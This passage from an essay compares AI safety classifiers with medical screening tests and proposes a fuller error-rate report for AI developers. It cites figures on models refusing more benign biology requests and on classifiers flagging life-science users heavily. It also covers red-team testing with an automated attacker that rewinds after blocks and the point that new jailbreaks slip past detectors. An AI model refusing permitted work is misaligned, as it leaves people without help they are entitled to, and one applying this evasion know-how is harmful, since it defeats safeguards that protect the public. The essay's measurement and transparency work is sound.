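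*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives part of the explanation. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and the model can pick up on those orders. When the researchers used only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, the model ranked patients about as well as guessing. Safety classifiers can appear more effective than they are for a similar reason. A classifier that reads a language model's replies may learn to flag refusals, and many of the attacks it detects will then be ones that had already failed. A developer can check for this by measuring detection only on attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

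Yet the same sepsis model seems to have helped patients in at least one hospital. In a randomized trial with 598 emergency patients, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent doctors and pharmacists the model's alerts for one group of patients and withheld them for the other. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial was small, and emergency patients differ from those on the wards in Michigan. But it measured whether the alert improved care, which can't be determined from error rates alone.

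### Where the comparison fails

Attackers change their methods to evade a classifier, and they can try again ten minutes after a block. Tumors don't adapt to a published threshold, so a detection rate for mammography may hold for years, whereas one for a jailbreak detector can be out of date within months. STARD also requires enough detail for others to replicate a test. Publishing that detail is harmless in mammography, but a developer who published a detection rate for every language would be telling attackers which one to use.

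Infections are a partial exception. In 2006, chlamydia diagnoses in one Swedish county fell by about a quarter. Ripa and Nilsson traced this to a strain that lacked the DNA that two common tests detect. They found the cause only because they could test the same patients in another way. Infected people had tested negative, gone untreated and passed the strain on, while the falling numbers looked like good news. A drop in a safety classifier's flags can be just as misleading.

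Follow-up is much harder for AI companies. The Swedish mammography researchers could link their participants to a regional cancer registry, but no registry lists the people who got a pathogen protocol from a chatbot. Even with such a registry, a comparable trial of two safety classifiers would be enormous. The mammography trial needed 175 interval cancers to estimate the ratio between its groups to within roughly 25% to 35%. At one missed attack per million exchanges, collecting 175 misses would take 175 million exchanges, and someone would have to find every miss.

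Patients also usually agree to screening. The invitation letters in the Swedish trial described the study, and 172 of the 106,106 women who attended opted out and received standard care. An AI company can't let users opt out of screening for weapons requests, because the people it is looking for would be the first to do so. It can still tell users that it screens their conversations and what may happen if one is flagged.

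The most important difference between medical screening and AI safety classifiers is who the errors harm. A woman who attends screening risks both a false alarm and a missed cancer, so she can weigh one against the other and decline. An AI user bears the false alarm, but strangers bear most of the harm from a missed attack, so users' preferences alone can't determine the threshold. Testing blood donors is a closer match than mammography because it mainly protects the patients who receive the blood. Blood banks turn away some healthy donors because a missed infection could kill a patient who had no say in the matter. Classifiers that detect suicidal users are closer to ordinary medicine, since the same person may suffer from either mistake.

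## What do AI developers publish, and what would an adequate report contain?

AI developers publish many numbers about their safety classifiers, but rarely all the ones needed to fill in the two-by-two table. Anthropic described the safeguards on its Fable models three times between June and September 2026: when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter cyber classifier, when it narrowed the biology classifier, and when it released Fable 5.1 with a system card.

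| | Cyber classifier, June 30 | Biology classifier, August 7 | Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | no | no, only an 85% cut in biology fallbacks | no |
| Audited false-positive rate | no, only that benign requests trigger it "more often" | no | block rates on traffic that a language model graded as defensive |
| Detection rate and test set | over 99%, for one reported technique | no | at or near 100%, on an internal set of harmful examples |
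| Predictive value | no | no | no |
| Base rate | no | no | no |
| Breakdown by group | no | not by user | by type of task, not by user |
| Uncertainty | no | no | error bars on a test with an automated attacker |

Anthropic's best published flag rate is still the one in January's Constitutional Classifiers++ paper. The paper reports a rate of 0.05% of queries over a month of live traffic, but the figure covers only weapons.

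The August post does not give a miss rate for either before or after the change. It says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content. That could mean it catches 99% of harmful requests or 90%, and at 90% it would miss ten times as many. The 85% cut in fallbacks is compatible with either rate.

The September system card is more informative. To measure false alarms, Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of them each newer model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The result is close to an audited false-positive rate on real traffic, although the card describes no human check of the language model's labels.

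The detection figures are weaker. Fable 5.1 scored so well on the internal set of harmful examples that the set can no longer show whether a later version is better. In a separate test of searches for software flaws, Anthropic drew its sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up, so the sample excluded any attack the probes missed. This is another case of verification bias.

A third test more closely simulates a skilled attacker. A language model without safeguards can call the protected model up to 400 times. It is shown each block and can rewind the conversation to try something else. The attacking model's tasks include building ransomware and exploiting known flaws, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

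SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more benign ones. OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that the model is better than Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both can be true, because OpenAI tested challenging requests from production and red-teaming, while SecureBio tested biology. A biologist who read only the overview would expect fewer unnecessary refusals, even though Astra may well refuse more of their benign requests than Sol did.

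### What 11.4 million bans can show

Anthropic (2026) reports bans and appeals for January to June 2026 on its Transparency Hub. An earlier version of the page has the figures for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
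| Appeals ÷ bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned ÷ appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned ÷ bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but misuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic bans accounts for dangerous requests, but also for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, and the Hub doesn't list bans by reason. A spammer who uses a script to open 100,000 accounts could add 100,000 bans. The Hub also doesn't show how many bans began with a classifier's flag.

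The 10.6% is the share of appeals that were overturned, not the false-positive rate, which is a share of all harmless accounts. The people who appeal are also not a random sample of those banned. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, while spammers may just open another account, which would make the overturn rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all bans. However, reviewers can also reject an innocent person's appeal, which lowers the overturn rate.

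The table shows three error rates that fit the published counts, assuming every reversal was correct and was of a ban from the same six months.

| Wrongful share of bans | Wrongful bans | Predictive value of a ban | Wrongful bans that appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37% | 42,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1% | 114,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 10% | 1.14 million | 90% | 3.7% |

Under these assumptions, the counts establish only the first row, and only as a minimum. The tripling of the overturn rate is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or cleared a backlog.

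To estimate what share of its bans are wrongful, Anthropic could have a second team re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If the team found 20 wrongful ones, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting an automated system's actions isn't enough to measure its mistakes, because someone has to judge whether each action was right.

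Comparing counts between companies is even riskier. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's count is 15,079. The difference could reflect the number of users, how many of them upload images, or how hard each company looks. Definitions also differ. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings to users under "suspension", and that one piece of content can produce several actions.

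### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry other people's content, requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Small companies are exempt unless their service is very large.

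The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) created a form for reporting on moderation systems. Since July 2025, companies have had to report accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate) separately for each system, and explain how they calculated them. The form also includes a measure of how much users see illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views, which is a kind of base rate. Companies should describe how error rates differ between groups "where possible". The form lists the false-positive rate and the miss rate only as examples of what companies may add.

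The form doesn't specify which cases a company should test its system on or who should label them. Before the form existed, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law allows deficient reporting because it doesn't specify a test set.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports on the new form from eight large platforms. Their figures allow a check that the form doesn't ask for. With *A* for accuracy, *P* for precision, *R* for recall and *b* for the share of violations in the test set, the errors are the missed violations plus the false alarms, so

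1 − *A* = *b* × [(1 − *R*) + *R* × (1 − *P*) ÷ *P*].

Solving for *b* shows what kind of test set could have produced the three published numbers. The last column below gives *b* for five of the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
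| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that about 10,800 of every million items break the rules and the automated systems catch 16 of them. A system that never flagged anything would be almost exactly as accurate. The low recall may reflect an unusual definition, since YouTube reported recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

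TikTok and X seem to have tested their systems mostly on violating content, perhaps on items already flagged, so their recall figures may leave out violations that nobody noticed. Snapchat's three numbers can't all describe the same set of cases, though they could be averages over several systems or countries. Reporting on a common form made these problems visible but didn't make the companies' figures comparable.

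The DSA only partly covers AI services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, above the threshold of 45 million. The stricter duties begin in January 2027 and include independent audits. Very large services must also break down their accuracy figures by language. It is unclear whether the ordinary chat function will ever come under these rules.

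Anthropic counts only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. According to a support page, its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold for stricter rules in the six months to October 2025, so it reports once a year under the basic rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) has a short overview and a separate spreadsheet. The overview explains that Claude-based classifiers look for particular violations and that Anthropic's search provider blocks illegal web addresses. It gives no error rates, and notes that the official form doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Even a complete form might not help a biologist whose virology questions are blocked in a private chat, because an error rate for the covered features may not apply to the classifier that blocks them.

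OpenAI's report for 2024, from before the standard form became mandatory, gave little information under the heading "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error". OpenAI wrote that people usually review the violations that lead to account terminations, and that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and is not an error rate. An improvement of about 42% could be a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.60 to 0.85. OpenAI completed the standard form for 2025, and its cover letter refers readers to that form for the data.

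### A one-page report

The items missing from these disclosures fit on one page. The report below, for the made-up service, follows medical practice in giving counts, thresholds and intervals. It omits the true totals of 100 attacks and 10 misses because a real operator wouldn't know them. Any details not in the earlier examples are invented.

| Item | Report for June |
|---|---|
| Policy and unit | Requests for help with biological weapons. One prompt with its reply counts as one exchange. Requests in the safety margin count as benign. |
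| Traffic and dates | All 10 million exchanges from June 1 to 30, on the chat app and the developer platform. The classifier scored every one. |
| Threshold and action | 0.8, fixed in May. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. |
| Flags | 5,000, or 500 per million exchanges |
| Audited predictive value | Reviewers who couldn't see the scores read 500 random flags and found 9 attacks: 1.8% (95% interval 1.0% to 3.4%). The false-positive rate is therefore about 0.05%. |
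| Detection of planted attacks at this threshold | Plain requests: 495 of 500, or 99% (98% to 100%). Published jailbreaks: 450 of 500, or 90% (87% to 92%). New attacks by paid red-teamers: 20 of 100, or 20% (13% to 29%). |
| Limit on misses | Reviewers found no attacks in 10,000 random unflagged exchanges. Up to about 3,000 misses are possible, so the detection rate on live traffic could be as low as 3%. |
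| Burden by user group | Life-science accounts: 3,900 flags in 20,000 exchanges (19.5%). Everyone else: 1,100 flags in 9.98 million (0.011%). |
| Bans and appeals | 63 bans. 12 users appealed and 5 won. A second team re-examined the other 51 bans and reversed 4. |
| Changes since May | The policy now allows questions about lab results. Flags fell from 800 to 500 per million. Detection of the same 500 published jailbreaks went from 91% to 90%. |

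An audit has to go beyond appeals because they miss some wrongful bans. Appeals, 42% of which succeeded, identified 5 wrongful bans among the 63. The second review found 4 more, bringing the total to 9, or 14%.

The last row gives information that Anthropic's August post left out. Flags fell by more than a third while detection of a fixed set of attacks barely changed, which suggests that the classifier got better at distinguishing attacks from other requests.

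The limit on misses is the most embarrassing entry for a developer, because a detection rate between 3% and 100% gives almost no information. Developers will be tempted to publish only the 99% rate for plain requests. But the wide range is accurate, and a regulator can see from it that a larger or better-targeted audit would be worth paying for.

### Objections to publishing this much

The most serious objection is that such a report would help attackers. Someone who reads that the classifier catches 90% of published jailbreaks but only 20% of new ones knows to focus on new ones. An attacker could learn this without the report by trying ten jailbreaks of each kind, but that would produce about 11 flags and perhaps a ban.

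This is a good reason to hold back some of the detection row. A developer could publish broad ranges, such as "below 50%", without naming the weakest attack type, and release the details once it has fixed the weakness. Delaying the whole report would be a mistake, because a six-month-old figure might describe a system that no longer exists. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch. The objection doesn't apply to the flag rate, the predictive value and the number of reversed bans, which would help an attacker very little.

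Outside auditors can check information that the public can't see. Anthropic let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its old and new cyber safeguards, and reported that the center's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That is some reassurance, but even a rough number would have been more useful.

Privacy constrains audits because they involve reading people's conversations. Anthropic partly avoided this for Fable 5.1 by having a language model grade the traffic and using an aggregation method designed to protect users, but people still have to check a sample of the grades. Figures for small groups can also expose individuals, so a developer can merge any group with fewer than, say, 50 users into a larger one. A developer can find unequal treatment of dialects without recording anyone's ethnicity by sending the same harmless prompts in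 each dialect, as Kim and colleagues did.

Everything except the limit on misses takes a modest amount of work. At five minutes per flag and one minute per unflagged exchange, the reading for the predictive value takes about 42 hours and the reading for misses about 167. Together they would take one person about five weeks, plus the time to write the planted attacks and review the bans. A service with a hundred times the traffic could still estimate its predictive value from 500 flags, because the width of the interval depends on the sample and hardly at all on the total. Lowering the limit on misses to 30 would require reading a million exchanges, about 100 times as many, which few companies will do every month. A company could repeat the less time-consuming parts monthly and search for misses once a year.

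Developers may worry more about a headline such as "98% of safety alarms are false." It would accurately summarize the made-up report, but a rival that published nothing would look better. A developer could avoid the headline by raising its threshold, but reporting how many of the same planted attacks it detects at the new threshold would expose that. The unfair comparison with rivals that publish nothing is harder for one company to fix, and it is the best argument for making every large developer report the same items.
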